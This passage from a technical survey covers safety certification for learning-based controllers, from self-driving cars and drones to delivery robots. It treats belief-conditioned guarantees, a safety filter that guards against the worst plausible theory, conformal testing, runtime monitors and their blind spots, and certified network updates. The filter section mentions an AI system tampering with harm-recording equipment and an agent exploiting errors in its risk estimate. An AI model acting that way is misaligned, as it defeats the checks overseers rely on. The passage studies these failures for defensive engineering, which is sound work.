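Milder errors also matter. Suppose the software counts every observation twice, as it would after the camera upgrade described earlier. The probability it assigns to the truth then falls below 0.2 once the correctly computed odds against the truth reach 2, instead of 4. By the same calculation as before, the chance of this is between 36 and 46 percent, up from about 20 percent.

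One remedy that Jewson describes is to raise each likelihood to a power $w$ below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. Setting $w = 0.5$ exactly cancels the double counting. But usually nobody knows the right power, and a low one slows learning. The remedy also can't help with a misread signal, because it weakens the evidence without changing its direction.

Jewson also warns that ordinary Bayesian updating is very sensitive to outliers. Suppose the car uses bell curves centred on 0 metres per second for pedestrians and 4 for Segway riders, both with a standard deviation of 1. One faulty sensor reading of 5 metres per second then favours "Segway" by about 160,000 to 1. Curves with heavier tails reduce the effect of such readings, so the certifier should look at the shape of the likelihoods as well as their centres.

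Someone may also deliberately mislead the car. In the crossing example, a pedestrian who avoids slow steps always brings the probability of "pedestrian" below 0.2 after four movements. The 25 percent bound applies only to pedestrians who take slow steps 40 percent of the time. The model permits each of the four movements, so checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Tests during operation that measure how often each movement occurs are more likely to detect this, but four movements are very little data.

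### Guarding against the worst plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues propose a safety filter for AI systems in general that uses a version of this bound. The system's beliefs are probabilities assigned to theories of how the world works, and each theory predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. The filter blocks the action if the highest prediction among the theories that are still plausible is above a limit. They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The others could outvote that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the right one.

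To decide which theories are plausible, the filter ranks them by their current probability. It keeps a theory if that theory holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. The numbers below are invented:

| Theory | Probability | Share at its rank | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
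| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the filter keeps A, B and C and puts the risk at no more than 0.30. The average risk over all four theories is 0.054, so a limit of 0.1 would allow the action if applied to the average but block it if applied to the risk under the worst plausible theory.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the filter never discards the true theory and its estimate is never below the true risk. The proof uses a slightly looser bound on the posterior, which gives 0.4 where the formula above gives 0.25. If the four theories have equal priors, $\alpha = 0.05$ gives a guarantee of just under 80 percent. A 99 percent guarantee needs $\alpha$ below 0.0025. The filter then also keeps theory D, and the estimated risk rises to 0.90.

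The proof has demanding conditions. The true theory must be on the list, and someone has to know a lower limit on its prior to choose $\alpha$. The system has to compute the probabilities exactly and find the worst theory while running, and someone has to specify what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues list most of these as open problems, along with the danger that an agent learns to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

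They tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden rule, one of 1,024 possibilities, determines the average reward of each arm, and the machine explodes if any reward is too high. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the filter rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it rejected almost everything. In between, it did about as well as a filter that averaged over theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. If all 1,024 rules start out equally likely, a 95 percent guarantee needs $\alpha$ below 0.00005, where the filter would probably have blocked nearly every action. So the experiment gives little reason to prefer this filter to the averaging one at the settings where it is useful.

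When the filter rejected every action, the episode ended. That does little harm at a slot machine, but a car in the middle of a crossing can't stop choosing actions. The filter checks each action against the theories that are plausible now, and unless those theories' harm predictions include later belief changes, it has the same weakness as the replaced bound. A system could pass every check and still reach a situation where the filter rejects every action.

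The method is more convincing where data can't distinguish between theories. Suppose one theory predicts harm and another predicts recorded harm. While the recording equipment works, both fit the data equally well, however much is collected. An average over the theories could give the wrong one most of the weight. With a small enough $\alpha$, the filter very probably keeps both, and it can then block a first attempt to tamper with the equipment if the theory about real harm predicts that tampering is harmful.

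Bengio, Richardson and colleagues later applied a similar filter to a neural network that estimates probabilities for statements in ordinary language, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They argue that training is unlikely to produce a network that systematically underestimates harm. However, they measure harm by the ideal Bayesian belief given the training data, and leave open whether that belief accounts for the relevant hazards.

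### Testing the finished system

A developer can test the complete system, including its learning rule and any neural networks, instead of proving that its beliefs are reliable. The usual statistical tool is *conformal prediction*. The developer gives each test case a score, where higher is worse. If the next case is exchangeable with the tested ones, meaning that the order of the cases doesn't affect their joint probability, its score is equally likely to take any rank among them. With 99 test cases, the chance that the next score is above the 95th lowest is therefore at most 5 in 100. The developer doesn't need to know how the system works to use this method. But Ma and colleagues point out that it needs adapting for data that unfold over time, because successive moments in one run aren't exchangeable. A safety test can avoid this problem by giving each whole run a single score.

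*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) used this to check neural networks that approximate the value function of reachability analysis. Hu extended their method to filters that work on the joint state, using the crossing with 18 numbers.

Hu picks a level, such as 0.1, and considers only starting states for which the network's output is at least that high. No formula describes this region, so the software draws random joint states, each with positions, speeds and a belief, and discards those below the level. It then simulates ten seconds of driving from each remaining state, with the filter on, the opponent following its policy, and the belief changing with every observation. The score depends on the smallest safety margin during the run, and the run fails if that margin is negative.

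The developer then puts the number of failures into the binomial condition given earlier. For Hu's 438 failures in 20,000 runs, the certified safety level is 97.34 percent. The rank argument alone gives a slightly lower chance that the next run fails, $439/20{,}001$ or 2.2 percent, but that figure is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn.

Raising the level to 0.7 increases the certified safety to 98.7 percent, but the filter then accepts fewer starting states. In a problem with three cars, Lin and Bansal lowered the certified safety only from 99.999 to 99.974 percent, and the volume of states they could certify rose from 0.56 to 0.81.

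Developers may try many levels and report the best result. If they try 20, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be 20 times as high. With Hu's setting of 1 in 100,000, that chance is still at most 1 in 5,000, so a demanding confidence level protects against this problem with little drawback.

### The trusted inference region

Most of the failures came from the 475 runs, out of 20,000, in which the opponent at some point took an action that the car's belief had ruled out. Of these runs, 338 failed, or 71 percent. Of the other 19,525 runs, 100 failed, or 0.5 percent. Raising the level shrinks the safe set everywhere, including where the inference works well.

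Hu instead identifies the starting states from which inference is likely to go wrong. Hu simulated runs from a million random starting states, recorded whether the opponent's actions always stayed within the inferred set, and trained a classifier to predict this from the starting state alone. On 200,000 new states, the classifier rejected 4.67 percent and misclassified 0.92 percent. The *trusted inference region* consists of the states that the classifier accepts and that reach the required level. Hu then repeated the test with 20,000 new runs, all starting inside this region.

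| | Level alone | Trusted inference region |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 20,000 runs | 438 | 107 |
| Failures with wrong inference | 338 | 101 |
| Failures with correct inference | 100 | 6 |
| Certified safety | 97.34% | 99.21% |

The classifier's errors don't invalidate the second certificate. The 20,000 runs start from states that the classifier accepts, including those it accepts by mistake, so the failure count already includes the effect of its errors and would have been higher with a poor classifier.

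In the table, failures with correct inference fell from 100 to 6, even though the classifier learned to predict only wrong inference. The starts it rejects are probably difficult in other ways too, for example because the person is already close to the car. If it also rejects about 4.7 percent of the starts in the first test, more than a third of the rejected starts would have ended in failure. The improvement therefore comes from finding a small group of very dangerous starts, and may have less to do with the quality of the inference than the name suggests.

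The rejected starts still occur on the road. Hu suggests handing control back to a human driver or switching to a more cautious filter, but the 99.21 percent certificate doesn't cover either fallback. If the 0.79 percent bound on failures applies to the 95.3 percent of starts that are accepted, those starts add at most about 0.75 percentage points to the overall failure rate. To keep the total below 1 percent, the fallback can fail in at most about 5 percent of the rejected starts. Because the rejected starts are the hardest, the fallback needs its own test.

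Raising the level alone can also reach 99.21 percent, but Hu found that this rejects far more starts. The region works well here because wrong inference caused most of the failures. If the network's value estimates had been the main problem, a classifier that predicts wrong inference would have prevented fewer failures.

### What the certificate leaves out

Hu tested against one fixed opponent, so a different opponent could make the car fail far more often without contradicting the certificate. Testing against several opponents and certifying the worst result would help, and it lowers the confidence only slightly. But tests done before release can't include an opponent who studies the filter afterward.

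The certificate also depends on how the developer drew the starting states. If real encounters begin in some states up to ten times as often as the test did, the failure rate could rise from 0.79 percent to as much as 7.9 percent. A certifier should therefore compare the tested starting states with recorded ones. For the same reason, the result may not hold beyond ten seconds. Hu suggests repeating the check during longer drives, but the states a car reaches mid-drive may be distributed quite differently from the sampled ones.

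Hu's assumption that filtering doesn't change the interaction does little harm in the tests, because the filter was on and the count includes this particular opponent's reactions to it. The assumption is more doubtful once the car meets real people, who may learn that it yields and start stepping out in front of it, or when a developer uses the test results to adjust the filter. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, describe how new data change the policy and the new policy changes how others behave, which makes the data out of date.

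They avoid this circularity by updating the policy in rounds and adding a margin for the change in behaviour. Suppose a developer can show that an update changes the smallest gap in any run by at most 0.1 metres. If the developer counts every old run with a gap below 0.1 metres as a failure, the old sample still gives a valid bound for the new policy. The 0.1 metre limit is hard to justify, though, because it depends on how people will react to a car they haven't encountered yet.

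Other methods give weaker guarantees. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat the calibration with data from each new controller until the results stop changing. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this kind of iterative calibration is proven to converge, under a condition on how strongly behaviour responds, but has no proof of coverage after each update. Methods that adjust their error bounds during operation control the long-run average of errors, which a system can keep within its target even if most of its failures happen in the first week.

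## Monitoring the system in operation

Tests before release can't show when a system has left the conditions they covered. Engineers handle this with *runtime assurance*, which combines a capable controller that nobody has fully verified, a monitor, and a simple fallback with its own guarantee. The capable controller acts only while the monitor finds that the conditions for trusting it still hold.

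The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture. Zheng and colleagues describe a fallback that brakes, hovers or drives at restricted speed, giving up performance so that its safety can be proved. The learner can change every day without affecting the proof, as with any filter that uses nothing the system learns. However, the numerical thresholds for switching often come from tests, and Zheng and colleagues stress that such thresholds offer evidence rather than guarantees.

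A human driver or pilot is usually a poor fallback, because sudden handovers often end in accidents. Sudden corrections cause trouble even when the person stays in control. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), 83 people drove in a racing simulator. They felt more comfortable and more in control with a filter that corrected them gradually than with one that took over at the last moment, and the gradual filter was at least as robust.

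### What a monitor can check

Each of the usual signals reveals a different fault and misses others.

| Signal | What an alarm reveals | What the signal misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between predicted and observed motion | The model is wrong here and now | Errors in places the system hasn't reached |
| Action outside the inferred set | The inference hypothesis has failed | Misleading sequences of permitted actions |
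| Poor belief quality, such as 90 percent beliefs that are right 60 percent of the time | The learning rule or its likelihoods are wrong | Rare errors that the average hides |
| Failure rate | The certified rate no longer holds | Everything until failures have happened |

The failure rate is the most direct signal, but also the slowest. If a certificate allows one failure in 10,000 encounters and the true rate rises tenfold, the operator still sees only one failure per 1,000 encounters on average. Belief quality is faster to measure, but someone has to establish the truth afterwards. Hu's trusted inference region doesn't need this feedback, because it rejects a starting state before the encounter begins, but it can't detect a fault that develops later.

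Developers also use indirect signals, which can fail badly. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that estimated its safety from camera images using a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. They added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. One existing safety filter measured the disagreement among several predictors, which hardly changed because the predictors were all wrong in the same way. Another compared each safety estimate with an updated estimate one step later. The difference stayed at zero for several steps because both estimates came from a network trained on the same wrong model. The cars using these filters crashed. The gap between prediction and observation rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and a filter that used this gap steered the car away in time.

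A certifier should therefore ask whether the monitor compares the model with the world or only with itself.

### A bound that the system learns and then doubts

Jaime Fisac, Anayo Akametalu and colleagues built a monitor of the first kind in 2017, in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. They tested it on a quadrotor drone learning to fly up and down in a room without hitting the floor or ceiling. The drone's equations of motion contain a known part and an unknown acceleration $d(x)$, which depends on the state $x$ and covers everything the known part leaves out.

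The software measures $d$ in flight as the difference between actual and predicted acceleration. It then fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates a whole function from scattered measurements and gives a mean $\bar d(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ at every state. The bound on the unknown part is

$$\hat{\mathcal{D}}(x) = \big[\,\bar d(x) - z\,\sigma(x),\ \ \bar d(x) + z\,\sigma(x)\,\big],$$

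where $z = 1.96$ gives a probability of 95 percent. That figure applies to each state separately, so the chance that the bound holds at every state at once can be much lower.

Reachability analysis with this bound gives a value function $V$ and a safe controller, which takes over from the learner at the edge of the safe set.

Because a new analysis takes time, the software also checks the old one as it flies. With each new measurement, it updates the probability that the bound is right at the current state:

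$$\lambda(x) = P\big(d(x) \in \hat{\mathcal{D}}(x) \,\big|\, \text{all measurements so far}\big).$$

The value of $\lambda$ starts at 0.95, and the safe controller takes over if it falls below a threshold $\lambda_0$. Suppose the original estimate was 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared, which gives a bound of ±0.98, and $\lambda_0$ is 0.8. If new measurements move the estimate to 0.5 and leave the standard deviation unchanged, $\lambda$ is 0.83 and the learner keeps control. If they move it to 0.6, $\lambda$ is 0.78 and the safe controller takes over, although the best estimate is still well inside the bound.

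The safe controller comes from the same model that the software has just flagged as possibly wrong, but Fisac and colleagues prove that it can still prevent failure if the model is wrong only in some places. The states where $V$ equals some number between zero and its present value form a surface that the drone would have to cross to reach failure. If the bound is right everywhere on one such surface, the safe controller can keep the drone from crossing it, however wrong the model is elsewhere. For example, the model can be wrong near the floor as long as it is correct slightly higher up.

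Computing the probability that such a surface exists was too slow, because the numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once. The flights instead used $\lambda$, a lower bound on the probability that the safe controller will keep $V$ from falling in the present state. This bound does not guarantee safety for the whole flight.

In the first flight, the learner started with all its settings at zero and let the drone drop. The safe controller stopped the fall, and after about a minute of these interventions the learner could roughly follow the intended path. In the second flight, the software computed a new bound from only ten seconds of data, which made the safe set too large. Measurements near the floor soon lowered $\lambda$, and the safe controller kept the drone away from the floor until a better bound was ready.

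The third flight is the most informative. After 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan that disturbed the air near the floor. The drone with the check withdrew and stayed out of the disturbed air, while the drone without it hit the floor several times. This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but only in a problem with two state variables, height and vertical speed, which a motion-capture system measured accurately. The air higher up was also undisturbed, so the drone could retreat to where the model was still accurate.

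Later work has mostly kept the idea but changed how it is implemented. Cao and Bansal's filter works from camera images, for which nobody can write down equations of motion. At each step, it finds the state with the lowest safety value in a ball around the predicted state and acts on that, rather than computing a new value function when the model proves wrong. The radius of the ball depends on recent prediction errors. Each step takes about 40 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a robot arm that acts 15 times a second. However, the theorem about surfaces no longer applies.

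### Adjusting the margin from recent errors

Cao and Bansal set the radius by *adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). This method doesn't require exchangeable data, as ordinary conformal prediction does, because it makes a correction after every step.

Suppose the designer wants the prediction error to exceed the margin in a share $\alpha$ of steps. The software keeps a working value $\alpha_t$ and uses the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of past errors as the next margin. It then sets $\text{err}_t$ to 1 if the new error exceeded the margin and to 0 if it didn't, and updates

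$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and so widens the next margin. When $\alpha_t$ reaches zero the margin becomes infinite, which rules out a miss, and at 1 it becomes so narrow that a miss is certain. So $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps then gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\eta}{T\,\eta}.$$

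The bound needs no assumption about the data, which makes it attractive for a system whose surroundings change. But it follows from little more than the arithmetic of the updates. With $\alpha$ and $\alpha_1$ at 0.2 and $\eta$ at 0.05, the right-hand side is $17/T$. The bound is therefore uninformative for the first 21 steps, and it takes 340 steps, or about 23 seconds at 15 steps a second, to guarantee an average within 5 percentage points of the target.

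Meeting the target miss rate on average doesn't guarantee that rate at any particular moment. A car that spends a tenth of its time at junctions could miss at every step there and still average 20 percent. A run of steps without a miss also makes the method slower to react. With the same settings, each step without a miss raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01 and each miss lowers it by 0.04. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row make the margin infinite. After 40 steps without a miss, $\alpha_t$ is 0.6, and reaching an infinite margin can take 15 misses in a row, or one second at 15 steps a second.

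*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a successor that keeps the share of misses near the target over any local stretch of time. This is an improvement, but the guarantee still does not cover individual moments. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a method that reacts faster to shifts by also revising past errors, but its guarantee is again for the long run.

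Filters that use the method seem to be safer in practice. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the threshold at which a learned filter switches to its fallback. In 25 simulated drives of 1,000 steps among obstacles, a fixed threshold left the car in states rated unsafe for an average of 140 steps per drive. The adaptive threshold reduced this to 36 steps with a target of 0.2, and to 20 with a target of 0.1. However, the ratings come from the learned safety network itself, and comparing that network's successive estimates failed to detect the slippery zone. Both filters also cut the number of goals reached from about six per drive to about one. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft and don't certify the fallback.

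Cao and Bansal tested four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm with a tomato in a dustpan. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, their own filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the others. The formal statement behind these runs is far weaker than the results. With the settings used on the real arm, it implies that in at least 75 percent of runs, the prediction error exceeds the margin in at most 45 percent of steps, plus the $17/T$ term for the start. They acknowledge that the method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

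### Tests that may be checked at any time

An operator who checks the failure rate every morning with an ordinary 5 percent test will eventually get a false alarm, because every check is another chance for one. Sequential tests limit the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, often using Ville's inequality, so the operator can check as often as they like.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, apply such a test to image classifiers that keep adjusting their own parameters after release. The test compares the average error since release with the error before release. It raises an alarm when

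$$L_t > U + \epsilon,$$

where $L_t$ is a lower bound on the average error so far, $U$ is an upper bound on the original error and $\epsilon$ is the deterioration that the operator will tolerate. The lower bound holds at all times at once with probability 0.825 and the upper bound with probability 0.975, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 0.2. The classifier may change at every step, because each error counts against the version that made it.

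A classifier in operation usually receives no correct answers to compare with its own, so Schirmer and colleagues monitor its uncertainty instead of its errors. This works if high uncertainty goes with wrong answers often enough, which only labelled data can confirm. When they corrupted the images severely, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method in their main comparison. It did not go off on unchanged images or on satellite images where the error rose but remained tolerable. It also went off when a classifier broke down and put every image in the same class. For methods that adapt only the last layer of the network, uncertainty was too weak a signal, and the alarm failed until the researchers used a different signal.

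An average error rate taken since release also responds more slowly the longer the system has worked well. Suppose a classifier has been wrong 10 percent of the time, the operator tolerates 15 percent, and the error rate suddenly jumps to 50 percent. If the jump comes after 1,000 steps, the average takes another 143 steps to pass 15 percent. If it comes after 10,000, the average takes another 1,429. The statistical margin lengthens both delays. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the same kind of average, so the same arithmetic applies. The operator can restart the average regularly, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. If every monthly test independently had the full 20 percent chance of a false alarm it is allowed, the chance of at least one in a year would be 93 percent.

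The guarantee can also fail when the monitor and the learner use the same feedback. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that forecast 96 steps ahead and correct themselves from their errors. Two forecasts made one step apart share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so one surprise affects the monitor's score for 96 steps. This overlap violates the test's assumption that scores are exchangeable. In simulations where nothing changed, the test should have raised a false alarm in at most about 3 of 60 runs. It raised one in 2 or 3 runs when the outcomes were independent, and in 58 or 59 when they overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restores the guarantee if the scoring rule is fixed, but the monitor then collects evidence 96 times more slowly.

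False alarms matter mainly when the response to them can do harm. Here the software responded to an alarm by, among other things, resetting part of the learner. In 60 of 450 runs on recorded data, most of them with deliberately corrupted feedback, the forecasts went completely wrong. With the reset removed, this happened in one run.

The same study also found the opposite fault, in which the learner adapted to a lasting change so quickly that its errors no longer showed it. A monitor that tracked the learner's errors detected none of 45 such changes within 960 steps, while one that tracked the errors of a frozen copy of the original model detected 28, with no false alarms in the 45 unaltered runs. This detector has no valid formal guarantee either, because the errors are dependent, but running a frozen copy alongside the learner looks like a sensible precaution.

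### The room that a monitor needs

Every monitor takes time to react, and the system keeps moving meanwhile. A car at 20 metres per second that checks its predictions ten times a second, and needs ten observations to detect a fault, travels 20 metres before the alarm. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes another 25 metres:

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 \times 1 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 45 \text{ metres}.$$

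The monitor helps only if the car had 45 metres of free road ahead when the fault began. Raising the alarm after five observations would reduce this distance to 35 metres but cause more false alarms. If the car can see only 30 metres of free road and the monitor still needs ten observations, the car has to drive at about 15 metres per second or less.

A monitor can't create this room, so it needs a supporting reachability argument. The analyst starts with the fallback's safe set and works backwards through ten more steps, allowing the learner any available action at each one. The learner then has control only in states from which the fallback will still work when the alarm comes. The model used for this calculation has to cover a wider range of conditions than the model suspected of being wrong. If the fault is a wet road on which the brakes provide only 5 metres per second squared of deceleration,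 stopping takes 40 metres, and the total distance is 60 metres.

Under a belief-conditioned guarantee, the monitor may detect a wrong inference too late to prevent a collision. An action outside the inferred set is easy to detect, and the natural response is to guard against every hypothesis from then on. In the earlier crossing example, however, a pedestrian 2 metres from the lane whom the car has taken for a Segway rider may turn back at once. The monitor can detect this within a tenth of a second, but by then the car has passed its last stopping point and can't clear the person's path in time. The extra states that a belief-conditioned guarantee permits are exactly those from which the fixed worst-case policy can't guarantee safety. The monitor can limit the damage in later encounters, but avoiding a collision in this one depends on the inference hypothesis being true.

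Once the tomato has left the dustpan or an infusion pump has delivered a dose, no fallback can undo the act. The system has to check irreversible acts like these beforehand, and later monitoring can't count toward certification as protection against them.

### Suspension and reinstatement

A certificate that relies on a monitor has to state what happens after an alarm. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a US Navy prototype that can notify the users, start retraining or shut the system down. Retraining is not a reliable fallback, because in the paper's tests on images of rotated digits it kept accuracy up when the images changed slowly but made little difference when they changed quickly.

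Returning control to the learner is harder to get right than taking it away. The drone's software returned control as soon as confidence recovered. But confidence can recover because the drone has moved to undisturbed air, which provides no new information about the air near the fan. The planned path later led the drone back there, and it had to withdraw again. That did no harm in a room with space to climb, but a car may have no safe way to withdraw. The evidence for returning control should therefore come from the conditions that caused the alarm, for example from a test track or from a copy of the learner that runs without control.

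The rules might look like this for a self-driving car:

| Event | What the operator suspends | Condition for reinstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user acts outside the inferred set | Use of the belief, for the rest of the encounter | The encounter is over, and such events are no more frequent than the certificate assumes |
| Prediction errors exceed the bound | The learner's control | A new reachability analysis that includes data from the same conditions |
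| The failure rate exceeds the certified rate | The certificate, for every car with the same software | Someone has found the cause, corrected it and repeated the tests |
| The monitor or its sensors fail | The learner's control | The monitor detects a fault that engineers introduce on purpose |

The developer has to fix the thresholds before release, because an operator who loses money during every suspension will be tempted to loosen them. The system should also be reinstated only at a higher level of confidence than the one at which it was suspended. With a single threshold, control can switch back and forth several times a second, as it did near the edge of the safe set in the drone's first flight. Those interruptions also slowed the learning, because the learner got no data on the effects of the commands that were overridden.

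The certificate also needs a time limit for the fallback. A hovering drone runs out of battery, and a car stopped in a motorway lane still has traffic coming up behind it.

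## Deciding when an update needs a new certificate

A monitor's alarm can suspend a certificate, but most updates happen when nothing has gone wrong. A robot revises its belief several times a second, engineers refit its observation model to a year of recordings, and the company replaces a neural network with a better one. A certifier can't require new tests after every change in belief, because the robot would never be able to operate, but a certifier who never required them would soon be vouching for a system that is no longer in use.

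### Three changes to a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a cycle path. Like the car, it considers two hypotheses about anyone approaching, "pedestrian" and "Segway". A neural network measures people's movements from camera images, and Bayes' rule turns those movements into a belief. The certificate is based on 20,000 simulated crossings with the complete system and on a value function computed on the joint state.

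| Change | What survives | What the developer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New belief about a pedestrian | Everything | Nothing |
| Refitted observation model | Equations of motion, failure set, speed ranges for each type of person, fixed worst-case safe set | Value function on the joint state, time-to-learn, simulated crossings |
| New weights for the camera network | Everything that survives a refit, and the value function if measurement errors stay within the limits it assumes | Measurement of those errors, check of the likelihoods, simulated crossings |

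A belief that changed by the certified learning rule needs no new certificate, because the belief is part of the joint state. If the robot instead copies a belief from another robot in the fleet, the resulting joint state may have a negative value. The analysis shows that the robot can stay out of such states only when every change follows the rule.

The refit can make the robot less safe in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose new recordings change the probability of a slow step from 0.4 to 0.3 for a pedestrian and from 0.1 to 0.15 for a Segway rider. A slow step now favours "pedestrian" by 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, so a robot starting from even odds needs three slow steps instead of two before it ignores the Segway hypothesis. But any other movement now favours "Segway" by only about 1.2 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1. If the odds against "Segway" have reached 16 to 1, the robot needs eight such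 movements instead of four to bring the hypothesis back above the threshold of 0.2. A robot that has mistaken a rider for a pedestrian therefore takes twice as long to correct the mistake. The developer can't argue that slower learning is safer and has to compute the value function again.

In the meantime, the robot can fall back on the fixed worst-case safe set, which doesn't depend on the observation model. It will wait longer at the cycle path, but it can keep working.

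The developer could also prepare for refits by taking the worst case over a range of likelihood ratios, for example 2 to 4 for a slow step and 1.2 to 1.5 for other movements. The belief-space Isaacs equation can do this in the same way it already takes the worst case over sensor errors. The resulting value function holds for every refit inside the range and adds no variables to the state, but its safe set is smaller, so the certificate is less permissive.

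New weights for the camera network leave the value function intact as long as the measurements stay within the error limits it assumes. However, the evidence for those limits came from tests of the old network. The developer has to measure the errors again and check that the likelihoods still match what the network reports. The simulator and the recorded starting states are still good, so repeating the 20,000 runs is mostly a matter of computing time. (If the new network only proposes actions to a safety filter that uses nothing from it, the filter's proof stands.)

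Four questions settle most cases, in this order:

1. Does the change alter what the robot is for, or where it works and among whom? If so, the hazards may be different and the developer has to start from the hazard analysis.
2. Does the analysis already range over the thing that changed, as the joint state ranges over beliefs? If so, the certificate stands.
3. Does the change lie inside a set that somebody certified in advance? If so, the developer only has to show that it does.
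4. If not, which assumptions and test results depend on the part that changed? The developer redoes those and keeps the rest.

A range of likelihood ratios is fairly easy to certify in advance, but a neural network has thousands or billions of weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them which combinations are safe.

### Certifying a set of networks in advance

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) certifies a range of updates in advance for small networks. The method starts from a policy network that is already safe at one task and computes an interval for each of its weights. Every network whose weights all lie within these intervals is provably safe at that task. The paper calls this set of networks a *Rashomon set*. A developer can retrain the network for a new task and keep the safety guarantee for the first one, as long as the weights stay within their intervals.

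The developer labels an action unsafe in a state if it could lead to a failure at the next step. Software then lists every state that has at least one unsafe action. The network gives each action a probability and the agent takes the most probable one, so the policy is safe if that action is safe in every listed state.

The most probable action is awkward to optimise because it changes abruptly, so the method uses the total probability of the safe actions instead. If a state has $m$ safe actions, the most probable action is safe whenever that total is above $m/(1+m)$. With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. Above that, at least one safe action has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3. The condition is stricter than necessary. A policy that gives the two safe actions 0.45 and 0.15 and the only unsafe one 0.40 would choose a safe action, but it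 fails the test because its safe total is 0.60, which is below 2/3.

Next, the method makes the intervals as wide as it can. If $\theta_i$ are the original weights, $\alpha_i$ the half-widths of the intervals and $M$ the largest number of safe actions in any listed state, it solves

$$\max_{\alpha \ge 0} \sum_i \log \alpha_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{|\theta'_i - \theta_i| \le \alpha_i}\ \min_{s}\ \sum_{a\ \text{safe in}\ s} \pi_{\theta'}(a \mid s) \;>\; \frac{M}{1+M}.$$

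*Interval bound propagation* avoids having to try every combination of weights inside the intervals, which would be impossible. It passes ranges of numbers through the network, layer by layer, and produces, for each output, a range that is sure to contain it. If even the bottom of that range satisfies the condition, every network in the set does.

Retraining then proceeds as usual, except that after each step the software moves any weight outside its interval back to the nearest end. For example, a weight that started at 0.50 with a half-width of 0.03 and moves to 0.56 is set back to 0.53. Because the intervals stay centred on the original weights, the thousandth update is as safe as the first. Comparing each version only with the one before it doesn't give this protection, since many small changes can add up to a large one.

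The experiments use two grid games. In Frozen Lake, an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice, and the second task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the second task rearranges them. Anisimov and colleagues compared their method with unrestricted retraining and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the first task. The table shows how safe the agents still were at the first task after learning the second, averaged over ten training runs. A risky state is one with at least one unsafe action.

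| Retraining method | Frozen Lake 4×4, risky states handled safely | Frozen Lake 4×4, safe episodes | Frozen Lake 8×8, risky states handled safely | Poisoned Apple, risky states handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 49% | 93% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 79% | 93% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, an agent that chose safely in 88 percent of the risky states still fell through the ice in nine episodes out of ten, because the states where it chose unsafely lay on its route. In Poisoned Apple, by contrast, all three methods produced only safe episodes, so the bad choices were in states that the agent didn't visit. A test that only played the game would have missed those choices.

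The restriction hindered learning the second task only slightly on these problems. Every method solved the second task on the small Frozen Lake grid. On the 8×8 grid, SafeAdapt succeeded in 88 percent of runs and the other methods succeeded in all of them. In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt matched unrestricted retraining on the second task, but its reward on the first fell from 1.96 to 0.91, a loss of about one apple. The guarantee permits this drop because it doesn't require the agent to keep performing well on the first task.

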